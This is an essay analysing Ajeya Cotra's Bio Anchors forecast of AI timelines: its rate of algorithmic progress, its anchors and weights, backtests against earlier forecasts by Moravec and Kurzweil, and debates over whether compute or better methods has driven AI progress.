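Cotra's low estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown retrained six leading programs from 2012 to 2019 that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They trained each one until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The 2019 program needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, which means that methods became about 1.7 times as efficient each year.

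Alexander quotes two other pieces of evidence from the report that pointed to similar rates. Commercial software for a type of optimisation problem had halved its running time every 13 months over 21 years on fixed hardware. Christiano thought the results of Grace's 2013 study of six fields were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3.5 years. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, so large groups of researchers could work directly on improving performance. They couldn't do the same for a transformative task, because nobody had yet trained a model to perform one. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment, and that some readers would want to adjust the other way.

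Those readers would have been right. Alexander explains that later research found rates of algorithmic progress that differ by a factor of ten, depending on the difficulty of the task. Researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains for matching a 2012 result, which is easy by later standards, but much more remains to be gained on tasks that only the best models can do. Measured in powers of ten, about two thirds of Cotra's shortfall came from using the ImageNet rate of 1.7-fold a year when the relevant rate was 3-fold, and the rest came from her own adjustment.

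But replacing Cotra's rate of improvement in methods with the measured one would have made little difference, because Bio Anchors capped the total gain from better methods at a thousandfold, or three powers of ten. The medium-horizon gap was 12 powers of ten, so physical compute had to supply the other nine. On Cotra's inputs, physical compute grows by about three powers of ten by 2025 and a quarter of a power of ten each year after that, so it reaches nine in about 2049, close to the report's median. If methods improve threefold a year, they reach the cap in 2026 instead of 2040, but physical compute, which depends on chips and budgets, still takes until 2049. Removing the cap as well would move the date to about 2034.

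This calculation uses only the middle value of one anchor, and the full model would give a less tidy result. Still, it shows that the single wrong parameter Alexander identified was two, a rate and a limit. The limit looks at least as mistaken as the rate. Tripling every year for six years gives a gain of more than 700-fold, which is nearly all that Cotra allowed the medium-horizon anchor for the rest of the century and well beyond what she allowed the two anchors that require the least compute.

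### Do the anchors cancel out?

Critics have mocked the evolution anchor because nearly all the computation it counts took place in worms and other tiny animals that had little to do with how human intelligence evolved. They ask why anyone should trust the other numbers from Cotra's procedure if it produced this one and she gave it a weight of 10%.

Alexander's reply that the extreme anchors cancel out is correct, but only because of the weights. The three anchors below medium horizon total 35%, as do the two above it plus the 10% for "none of these". The median therefore falls near the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, whatever the extreme anchors' estimates are. If the evolution figure were 10^51 instead of 10^41, the median date would hardly move.

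Cotra's averaging barely changed the median date, so including the worm-based estimate did little harm. But the balance between the high and low estimates isn't evidence that the date is right. If an engineer estimates the cost of a bridge from the price of steel, then adds one estimate based on the price of string and another based on the cost of the pyramids, the median may stay the same, but the two silly estimates add no support to the sensible one.

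The extreme anchors do affect the chance of very early or very late dates. Cotra included the evolution anchor to cover the possibility that AI training is scarcely more efficient than natural selection, and she gave evidence against it. Training AlphaStar took less computation than the world's animals do in one second, so if evolution were the right standard, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish.

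The weights were also Cotra's own judgement, and she said others could reasonably choose different ones. She put an 80% probability on training needing no more compute than the long-horizon anchor, but could see how someone might say a third. That lower probability would raise the median requirement above 10^38 FLOP and make the forecast date much later.

The forecast therefore depends mostly on the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra gave the most weight because she thought researchers could probably shorten a horizon of several months by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Alexander thinks we can now rule out the short-horizon anchor. METR, a testing organisation, has found that AI models already complete software tasks that take people hours, yet these models still aren't AGI.

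METR and Cotra use "horizon" to mean different things. METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model needs for each piece of feedback during training. Language models do much of their learning by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, yet they can do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this supports what several researchers had told Cotra, that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the training compute. The short-horizon anchor needs about 3,000 times less compute than the medium-horizon one. That difference amounts to three or four years of growth at the recent rate, but about nine at the rate Cotra projected for after 2025.

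### Rough guesses and fixed rates

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her effort on the compute requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithmic progress and spending. In a broader complaint that Alexander discusses, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any anchor will eventually become affordable, including a rerun of evolution.

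Alexander replied that the model assumes Moore's law will continue just as it assumes no meteor will hit the Earth, and that it is still useful for calculating a date. I think the relative importance of the assumption and the calculation varies by decade.

 

Until about 2040, cheaper chips account for only around a third of the growth in effective compute, and bigger budgets and better algorithms account for the rest. By the mid-2040s, spending has nearly reached its cap and most of the anchors have used up much of the algorithmic progress the model allows them. From then on the model depends mainly on Moore's law, so nostalgebraist's complaint is fair only for the later dates.

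He also questioned, in passing, the forecast of algorithmic progress. He quoted Cotra's admission that she had "done very little research" on it, noted that she had relied on one paper about ImageNet, and objected to how she had divided her time. Alexander thinks he had identified the real weakness.

Marius Hobbhahn criticised the model's fixed rates, which left it overconfident about timing. Suppose Cotra had allowed a 20% chance that methods would improve threefold a year with no ceiling. In that case, the calculation above gives a 50% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2034, while her published figures imply roughly 14%. Weighting the two gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 14%, or about 21%. The median would have moved much less, but readers would have seen that an early date depended on a number nobody had studied carefully.

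Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast, along with a spreadsheet that let readers change the inputs. The spreadsheet helped readers who already had better estimates, but it was less useful for finding out which inputs were wrong, since a reader had to suspect an input before changing it.

### Cotra's revisions

Cotra moved to earlier dates well before Crox's audit. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had previously given a 15% chance by 2036.

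Part of this change came from the evidence. AI had advanced surprisingly fast, and she now thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough. But she had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, which brings the date forward even if nothing else changes. The later probabilities are also a little odd, because they rise by 15 percentage points between 2036 and 2040 but by only 10 over the following decade. They imply that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040, it has just a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2050.

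In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all AI research and development by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that an AI could outperform the world's leading expert in any field. By February, in another post there, she thought her January forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative. She still considered the full automation of AI research much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, but wrote that for the first time "I don't see any solid trend we can extrapolate" to rule it out soon. These milestones differ from the economic transformation in Bio Anchors, so they can't be compared directly with its 2050 date, but they show how far she had moved from a forecast that gave only an 8% chance by 2030.

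### One wrong input?

Alexander finds the history of Bio Anchors encouraging because Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. But updating the growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP, after estimating that the models of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That estimate isn't based on brains or evolution. The corrected forecast keeps Cotra's method of comparing available compute with required compute, but replaces much of the biology she used to estimate the requirement.

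Cotra's model also gave very different dates when other people chose the inputs. Kokotajlo recalls changing each number in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right, around the time the report came out, and getting a median of around 2030. Hadshar kept Cotra's compute requirement but used forecasts of prices and spending from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, and got a median of about 2090. Whoever chose the inputs therefore deserves most of the credit for an accurate date.

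The same is true of many useful models, but people need to be able to check the inputs before they know the answer. Here they could check some of the inputs. Algorithmic progress was measurable, Cotra had named it as the input she had studied least, and by 2022 Hobbhahn was arguing from newer data that it was faster than she had assumed. The compute requirement is harder to check. Crox's lower figure depends on a rough guess about how much research AI could automate in 2024, and on Davidson's assumption about how much more compute it would take to automate the rest. If that assumption is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by about three years at the recent rate of growth, or by about eight if growth falls to the rate Cotra expected after 2025.

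## What would the method have said in earlier decades?

Backtesting checks a forecasting method by applying it to an earlier year with only the information available then. This check matters for Bio Anchors because its forecast date depends heavily on who chooses the inputs, and anyone choosing them now knows which choices turned out well.

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could run such a test fairly. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* points out that someone looking back can search a thousand trends and find one that AI followed, even if nobody had singled it out at the time. He expects somebody in 2040 to claim that everything since 2020 happened on trend, but he doesn't think we can know today which trend they will pick. He compares this to claiming that a coin always lands heads on certain occasions, but choosing the occasions after seeing how it landed.

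The best protection is to settle the procedure before calculating anything:

1. Choose the years to test, and report the results for all of them.
2. For each year, use only the brain estimates, hardware trends and AI methods that people had published by then.
3. Write down how to choose between rival estimates, how much money the project can spend, and what event the date refers to.
4. Calculate the dates, and don't change the rules afterwards.

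Even this can't remove hindsight completely, since whoever writes the rules today knows what happened next.

### Two anchors in four years

The backtest below covers 1988, 2000, 2010 and 2020. It takes the brain's speed from the best-known compute-based forecast of the time: Moravec's for 1988 and 2000, Kurzweil's for 2010 and Cotra's for 2020. It starts from the computing power that about $1,000 bought in each year, including a graphics card from 2010 onwards, and extends the growth rate that forecasters were using. It keeps budgets fixed, and it assumes no algorithmic progress because the early forecasters had no measured rate for it.

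The first anchor is the compute needed to run one brain, and it puts human-level AI in the year a $1,000 machine reaches the brain's speed. In 1988, $1,000 bought about 10^5 operations per second, a factor of 10^8 below Moravec's estimate of 10^13 for the brain. If the speed $1,000 buys grows tenfold every five years, it reaches 10^13 after 40 years, in 2028.

The second anchor is the compute of one lifetime of learning. A brain running at 10^13 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or about thirty years, does 10^22 operations. To do that many in one year, a project would need a machine about thirty times as fast as the brain. In 1988, a project spending $10 million, Moravec's price for a supercomputer, was 5.5 powers of ten short of that, so the method gives a date of 2015.

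| Year | Brain speed (FLOP/s) | $1,000 buys (FLOP/s) | Assumed growth | One brain for $1,000 | One lifetime for $10 million | Lifetime total (FLOP), and when a real training run passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10^13 | 10^5 | tenfold every 5 years | 2028 | 2015 | 10^22, by 2019 |
| 2000 | 10^14 | 10^9 | doubling every year | 2017 | 2008 | 10^23, about 2019 |
| 2010 | 2×10^16 | 10^12 | doubling every year | 2024 | 2016 | 2×10^25, about 2023 |
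| 2020 | 10^15 | 3×10^13 | doubling every 2.5 years | 2033 | already affordable | 10^24, by 2022 |

The first anchor does better than its reputation suggests. Its date moves around, but the date it gives in 2020 is only five years later than the one it gives in 1988. Somebody who always predicted AI in thirty years would have moved from 2018 to 2050 over the same period. However, this result depends on a budget of $1,000 to run one brain. With $10 million, the first three dates become 2008, 2003 and 2011, and all three have failed. Forecasters in 1988 could have defended either budget, and Moravec gave dates for both, so choosing the one that hasn't failed yet relies on hindsight.

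The lifetime anchor's dates have all passed. Training runs reached the lifetime totals later than the table predicted, partly because hardware improved more slowly after 2010 and partly because nobody spent $10 million on a single run until about 2020. GPT-3 fell a little short of Cotra's figure of 10^24 FLOP. Google's language model PaLM, published in April 2022, passed it with 2.5×10^24 FLOP, calculated from 540 billion parameters, 780 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) and the usual six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2×10^25 FLOP a year later, roughly Kurzweil's figure for the brain multiplied by thirty years.

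None of these models was human-level. Alexander had anticipated this in *Biological Anchors*, written when GPT-3 was still the usual comparison. He argued that if a lifetime of computation were enough, OpenAI should have stumbled on human-level AI while making a prototype of GPT-4. He thought this anchor probably left out what people inherit, since evolution has already shaped a baby's brain to learn from the right things.

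### The cost of training

The imaginary OpenPhil in Yudkowsky's essay says Moravec should have seen that training a brain-like system would take far more compute than running one, and suggests he missed this obvious point because he wanted an early date. Yudkowsky answers that the point seems obvious only to people who grew up with deep learning. In 1988, researchers could train neural networks only about three layers deep, because in deeper ones the signal that guides learning faded or grew out of control. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected that an AGI would need to learn a great deal, but he thought it would learn while it worked.

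Forecasters in 1988 could still have calculated the lifetime anchor by multiplying Moravec's brain speed by thirty years. Everyone knew that children take years to learn, and the calculation requires no knowledge of deep learning. But it would hardly have helped, because with $10 million to spend, switching from running one brain to training for one lifetime moves the date forecast in 1988 only from 2008 to 2015.

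The much larger correction in Bio Anchors comes from assuming that an artificial network needs far more experience than a person. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires about 3×10^34 FLOP, or thirty billion times her figure for a human lifetime. She based this on how much data recent networks had needed as they grew. No comparable evidence existed in 1988, so a backtest that gives Moravec this requirement tests a method that depends on what Cotra knew in 2020.

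### Would it always have said 2050?

Yudkowsky's OpenPhil claims that the same method "would also have pointed to around 2050" in earlier years, but neither simple anchor in the table gives that date for any of the four years.

The medium-horizon anchor can give that date, but only if earlier forecasters somehow knew the most important number, that training would take 3×10^34 FLOP. With the table's hardware trends and $10 million to spend on a year of computing, forecasters in 2000 and 2010 would then both have predicted about 2047. A forecaster in 1988, expecting slower hardware growth, would have predicted 2078. Bigger budgets or better methods would make all three dates earlier. Under these assumptions, the claim is roughly right for 2000 and 2010 but not for 1988.

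Karnofsky's real reply to Yudkowsky, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, gives a reason not to make that assumption. It says that he and Cotra would have given a later date than Moravec if they had talked with him in 1990, but only out of general caution. They would not have been making estimates like today's, he wrote, because "we didn't have enough information at the time for this to make much sense". In his lay summary of the Bio Anchors method, Karnofsky conceded that it "doesn't have much history", unlike climate modelling, which large numbers of experts had worked on for decades. The method's estimates were still "very much in flux" in 2020, according to Cotra's announcement of the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, so it is hard to show that it would have given a particular date in 1990.

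An honest version of Bio Anchors from an earlier year would probably have given an earlier date, for two reasons.

The first is the horizon, or experience per piece of feedback. Cotra told Filan that in 2015, AI systems learning Atari games had a horizon of only about seven seconds, judging by how heavily researchers discounted later rewards. By 2020, systems playing the strategy games Dota and StarCraft had horizons of five to ten minutes. She expected the increase to continue, so she didn't simply carry over the horizons of existing tasks. A forecaster in 2015 had less reason to expect such an increase and might well have chosen a shorter horizon. In Cotra's formula, cutting the horizon from 5–10 minutes to seven seconds reduces the training compute by a factor of roughly 40 to 90.

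The second reason is that Cotra gave less weight to requirements that developers could already afford. She told Filan that this adjustment stopped at about $30 billion, a price at which she considered the absence of a transformative model no evidence either way. By the table's figures, a lifetime of computation would have cost about $3 trillion in 1988, so the absence of human-level AI then was no evidence against that anchor. By 2020, the price had fallen to about $10 million, and Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. Under the same rule, the anchor would have had more weight in 1988, and the forecast date would have been earlier.

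Cotra was right to give less weight to an anchor once people could afford the compute it called for and still hadn't built human-level AI. But a forecaster who starts with a range of compute requirements and rules out the lowest ones as they fail should expect the forecast date to move later for as long as human-level AI doesn't arrive. It would be surprising for the date to stay at 2050 unless something else, such as faster growth in compute, happened to offset this.

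### Old methods with more compute

Yudkowsky proposed a backtest of his own, aimed at the way Bio Anchors treats algorithmic progress. If its halving time of two or three years also held in the past, he argued, we should be able to undo the progress by supplying the missing compute:

- AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, came ten years after the methods of 2006. That is time for three or four halvings, so 2006 methods should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.
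- GPT-2 came out in 2019, two years after the transformer. One halving fits in that time, so the network designs that came before the transformer should match GPT-2 with about twice its compute.

Yudkowsky thought both results were absurd. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to publish ways of training deeper networks, and even those worked for only a few layers. By the forecasting method's reasoning, 2006 techniques should reproduce any achievement of 2021 with about fifty times the compute.

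Kosoy raised a similar objection in the discussion that *Biological Anchors* reproduces. She asked whether Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that rearranged its user's sentences, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu, another commenter, answered that each method has a range in which extra compute helps, and beyond that range the gains fall off steeply. He said new methods use the same compute somewhat better, but they mainly help because they keep improving at scales where the old ones have stopped. On this view, researchers usually find a suitable method soon after the compute for it becomes available, so compute still determines the pace of progress. Kosoy saw no reason why performance should keep rising smoothly across completely different methods.

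Christiano measured progress in chess software by comparing Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. He found that modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute Fritz used. He found no useful number for how much compute old software would need to match modern software, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance".

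Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress by how little compute new methods need to match an old ImageNet result. Yudkowsky's test measures how much compute old methods need to match a new result. The two measures agree only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

The forecast needs the second kind of measurement because it estimates how much compute base-year methods would need to reach a level of performance that no model has come close to. Cotra used the first kind to estimate progress, so she would have underestimated it if new methods help more at larger scales.

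### LSTMs against transformers

Recent experiments bear on the GPT-2 half of the challenge. Before the transformer, researchers often built language models from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one step at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares how much training compute LSTMs and modern transformers needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text, using models of several sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.

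The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the largest scales typical of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. Two other estimates are similar. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain from the transformer at about 60 times, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 20 to 50 times for models trained with around 10^19 FLOP.

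At very small scales, the older design can even outperform the transformer. Sanderson and colleagues explain that a transformer compares every word in a text with every other word, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that part of the work. These comparisons are a poor use of a small amount of compute, but they are worthwhile in larger models.

The gap widens because the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Suppose a transformer trained with C FLOP has an error proportional to C^(−β), while an LSTM's error is proportional to C^(−α), with β larger than α. To match the transformer, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(β/α), so the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^(β/α − 1). If β is 20% larger than α, this ratio grows tenfold each time the transformer's compute grows by a factor of 100,000.

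Gundlach and colleagues also tested a "retro" transformer, without several of the refinements that researchers had added since 2017. It needed more compute than the modern version, but by about the same factor at every scale. Together, the refinements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. So the change of architecture, rather than the later refinements, caused the widening gap.

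On the GPT-2 test, Yudkowsky was right that a factor of two is far too small. Some of the 77-fold gap comes from those later refinements, but even if they account for a factor of ten, the LSTM would still need about eight times the compute. GPT-2 was also larger than the typical model of 2017, which should widen the gap further.

This is an extrapolation, since nobody in these experiments trained an LSTM as large as GPT-2. The runs were thousands of times smaller. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap. They found very little earlier research on scaling up LSTMs, whereas researchers had spent years tuning transformers.

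The LSTMs also kept improving throughout the range tested, which is less favourable to Yudkowsky. If that continued, they could match GPT-2 with perhaps a hundred times its compute, and a forecaster could still describe the transformer as a saving in compute, though a much larger one than Bio Anchors assumed. If they stopped improving at some larger scale, as Xu's account suggests old methods do, no amount of compute would let them match GPT-2, and the transformer could not be described as a saving in compute. The experiments are too small to settle which is true.

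The Go test is harder to judge because these experiments don't include Go. The chess comparison suggests that old methods would fail, and the networks of 2006 were much further from AlphaGo's than LSTMs are from transformers. A requirement of 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute therefore looks far too low, but nobody has a good estimate of how much would have been needed, or knows whether any amount would have been enough.

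### A gain that depends on the starting point

Most of the measured progress in language models seems to come from changes that help more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 for a model at the 2023 scale. Measured in powers of ten, two changes account for 88% of this gain. They are the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which researchers adopted after DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. At the smallest scales the team tested, the total gain was less than a hundredfold, even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested.

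This makes it harder to backtest algorithmic progress. The crossing-point formula assigns each year a single gain from better methods, M(t), but the gain also depends on the size of the training run. A forecaster in 2017 who compared the transformer with older networks in small experiments would have seen a modest improvement, or none. The large gain became visible only when somebody trained a model with enough compute. Ho and colleagues similarly warned about extending their own estimates to larger scales.

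The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the base year. Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts, which splits a network into parts and uses only some of them for each input, as an example of a technique that might make Bio Anchors obsolete, though he didn't expect it to succeed. Many developers have since adopted it, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it makes models about twice as efficient at any scale. They then consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use it. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold. A backtest of these models would therefore show rapid algorithmic progress if it started from the methods of 2012, but a single doubling if it started from the transformers of 2020.

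## Has compute been the main driver of AI progress?

Some new methods show their full value only in large training runs, so it is hard to divide credit for the resulting progress between the methods and the compute. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Shulman argued that forecasters should focus mostly on compute, and several readers tested his argument.

"Compute drives AI progress" could mean that compute was necessary, so better methods alone would not have produced today's AI. It could also mean that growth in compute caused most of the improvement, or that compute is the best predictor of what AI will do next. Compute could have been necessary even if better methods caused most of the improvement, and it could be the best predictor of progress without being the main cause.

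### Shulman's case

On Shulman's account, AI progress has three inputs: compute, human work on research and software, and time, since some steps have to wait for others. More compute improves programs directly and also lets researchers run more experiments and try methods that would be useless on small machines. Over the history of the field, compute grew by many powers of ten, while human labour grew by only a few. Shulman thought that growth in hardware explained more of the progress than growth in labour, on any plausible division of the credit. Forecasters should include all three inputs but model compute most carefully, because it has changed the most.

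He drew several conclusions about dates:

- The computation used by evolution makes very high estimates of the requirement, such as Hanson's, hard to defend.
- A system with less compute than an insect's brain is less likely to be enough for AGI than one in the middle of the range.
- Spending on compute was rising so fast that the next decade or so would cover much of the distance to a level that should be more than enough. Forecasters should put a lot of probability on those years.
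- If Moore's law and similar trends died and the inputs stopped growing, the chance of AGI in any given year would fall.

In December 2021, when the headline date in Bio Anchors was 2052, Shulman advised concentrating on the next decade. Five years later that advice looks good, since many forecasters now expect AGI around 2030. He based it on how fast spending was growing, so he didn't need to know exactly how much compute AGI requires. But AGI hasn't arrived, so for now his advice is supported only by current opinion.

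Shulman also thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". He admitted that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, and noted that Moravec and Kurzweil, like the computer industry in general, had not foreseen the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern by which smaller transistors used proportionately less power, which let chips run faster without overheating. But slow hardware explains Kurzweil's missed target better than Moravec's, because the computers Moravec forecast in 1988 arrived early and the household robots he expected by 2010 still did not arrive on time.

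Shulman's main evidence for Moravec was that an AI boom had come, that it used enormous amounts of compute, and that it was in "the right region of compute space". GPT-3's training took about 3×10^23 FLOP, which by Moravec's 1998 estimate is about as much as a brain does in a century. Moravec extrapolated that estimate from the retina, so it is impressive that it came this close to a human lifetime. But models have since used hundreds of times more compute without reaching human level.

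Finally, Shulman accused Yudkowsky of treating the fact that hardware isn't the only thing that matters as if it showed that hardware isn't the most important thing.

### Kosoy's objection and Xu's reply

Kosoy answered that Shulman had compared the wrong quantities. What AI can do depends on the available compute and the known methods. Labour affects how quickly people discover new methods, so methods can improve a lot while labour stays the same. Suppose a fixed group of researchers doubles the efficiency of AI methods every year. After ten years the methods are about a thousand times more efficient, though labour hasn't grown. Comparing growth in compute with growth in labour would miss the researchers' contribution.

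Shulman agreed that when two trends rise together, they can't by themselves show which contributed more, so he relied on evidence that separates them. Some experiments run old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. Sudden changes in hardware, such as the end of Dennard scaling or the arrival of programmable graphics chips, serve as natural experiments. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu also compared how well compute and labour predict the results of individual papers. Shulman thought this evidence showed that hardware had contributed more, measured in powers of ten, though software had contributed too.

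Kosoy wasn't convinced. Besides her question about Eliza and GPT-3, she asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the search technique in traditional chess programs, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute. She also asked whether support vector machines, a popular learning method before deep learning, could match modern image classifiers. If these older methods can't, those results required new methods as well as compute.

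Xu thought new methods help mainly by extending the range over which compute is useful, and proposed counting that part of the gain as hardware progress. Suppose, for example, that an old method stops improving at 10^20 FLOP, while a new method is no better up to that point but keeps improving until 10^24. A laboratory using the old method at 10^20 FLOP would gain nothing from the new method alone or from ten thousand times more compute alone, but would get a much better model with both.

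Xu would credit the hardware, but the example gives no reason to credit it over the method. His choice makes sense if researchers reliably find a new method soon after an old one stalls, because compute is then what limits progress. Someone who thinks the transformer could easily have come ten years later should credit the transformer. Nobody can rerun history to find out which view is right, but people have repeatedly found ways to use more compute, which gives Shulman's argument some support.

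Another commenter, jacob_cannell, agreed with Shulman that hardware had been important in the past but expected software to matter more in future. He argued that Moore's law was running into physical limits and that machines were at or near the brain's level of computing power. If so, most of the remaining uncertainty would be about algorithms, and the important ones tend to change how quickly performance improves with compute.

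### Fifty-fold or a thousandfold

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because old programs still run and the results have a common scale. Christiano compared Fritz and Stockfish 8 using measurements by a researcher called Hippke. He avoided later versions of Stockfish that contain a neural network because their strength depends partly on the compute used to train it.

Christiano estimated that modern hardware would have let someone win the 1995 championship while spending far more than 1,000 times less on compute, compared with a 50-fold saving from modern software. Hardware's contribution is much larger even on a log scale, at more than 3 powers of ten against 1.7 for software. Christiano found this more striking because investment in chess software had grown much faster than investment in hardware.

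Software looks far more important than hardware if the goal is instead to play as well as a program from 2015, because old software can't reach that level with any realistic amount of compute. Both answers are correct, because software and hardware multiply each other's effects and the share credited to each depends on the target level of play.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, looked at the graph and guessed that, ignoring constants, a program's rating is roughly log(log(compute)) + t, where t is time and stands for improving software. If compute grows exponentially, as e^t, the first term becomes log(t). The rating then rises at a rate of 1/t + 1, where 1/t comes from compute and 1 from software. Compute contributes more until t = 1, after which software contributes more and compute's share keeps shrinking, even though compute still grows exponentially. Steiner warned that other problems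 would behave differently from chess, but his formula shows that the main driver of progress can change partway through a field's history.

Shulman pointed out that new algorithms work badly on old hardware, which suggests that programmers adapt their software to the machines they have. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beat older programs on equal resources, except on computers too old to have enough memory to load it. So much of the software progress in chess would have helped earlier chess programs too. Shulman's point holds better for language models, since the transformer's advantage over older networks is much smaller in small training runs.

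### Dividing the credit in deep learning

Researchers can handle the problem of order by calculating the improvement from adding better algorithms first and more compute second, then doing the reverse, and averaging each factor's contribution. These averages are called Shapley values. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* applied them to a hundred image classification programs. Better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months and accounted for roughly 45% of the improvement, with compute and data accounting for the rest.

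For language models, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* attributes about two thirds of a decade's improvement to larger scale. Compute grew faster than efficiency in the early years of deep learning. If training compute doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, as Epoch AI has estimated, it grew more than ten-thousandfold. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain in efficiency over nearly the same period, and concluded that a good model of AI progress should include both compute and efficiency. So in 2021, Shulman had good evidence that compute had contributed more.

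Newer measurements give methods a larger share. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models on a single scale of ability by combining their results on 38 tests. They then used a simple equation:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's gain with compute alone would take e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year.

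Total ability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods supplied slightly more than half of that, and extra compute supplied most of the rest. But the estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the total. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Taken alone, the Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold gain in efficiency each year, while the two earlier generations imply four- or fivefold gains. The team didn't know why the gains differed so much.

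*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, compares three lower estimates: one from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and one from work by Gundlach and colleagues on the falling price of AI. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) got an even lower figure by training small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025.

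| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | about 1.9-fold | Small models, public methods and data |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 2.8-fold | Compute needed to predict text equally well |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 3-fold | Falling prices of open models, after removing cheaper hardware |
| Amodei, 2025 | about 4-fold | An informed guess |
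| Ho and colleagues | about 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | Many tests of ability, leading models |

Physical training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year in the data Crox used to audit Bio Anchors. Compute contributed slightly more than better methods if methods improved threefold a year, but clearly less if they improved sixfold. Both estimates are reasonable, so we can't say with confidence which contributed more in the early 2020s.

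Patel and Han's models used at most 10^19 FLOP, so their low figure fits what Gundlach and colleagues found about scale. In those runs, better data made training 12 times as efficient over six years, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They think its main value was to make much larger training runs possible, by preventing the failures that occur when networks and clusters grow. Xu gives a similar account of what new algorithms do, but Patel and Han couldn't test this idea because their experiments measured only efficiency in small runs. Credit for better data is hard to divide between compute and algorithms, because developers need human judgement to design the filters and compute to test them.

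### How growing compute inflates the measurements

Even a correct measurement of algorithmic progress can partly reflect growth in compute. Davidson (2026) explains this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports that its methods became about 3.3 times as efficient.

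Some of that gain may exist only because the new run was larger. The company could remove this effect by training a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods need 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

Davidson thinks the difference is usually small, because companies probably compare new methods with ones only months old, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. The bias is much worse in comparisons across a decade. Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but could account for less than a hundredfold at small scales. In *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of that work, they suggest that much of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from growth in compute.

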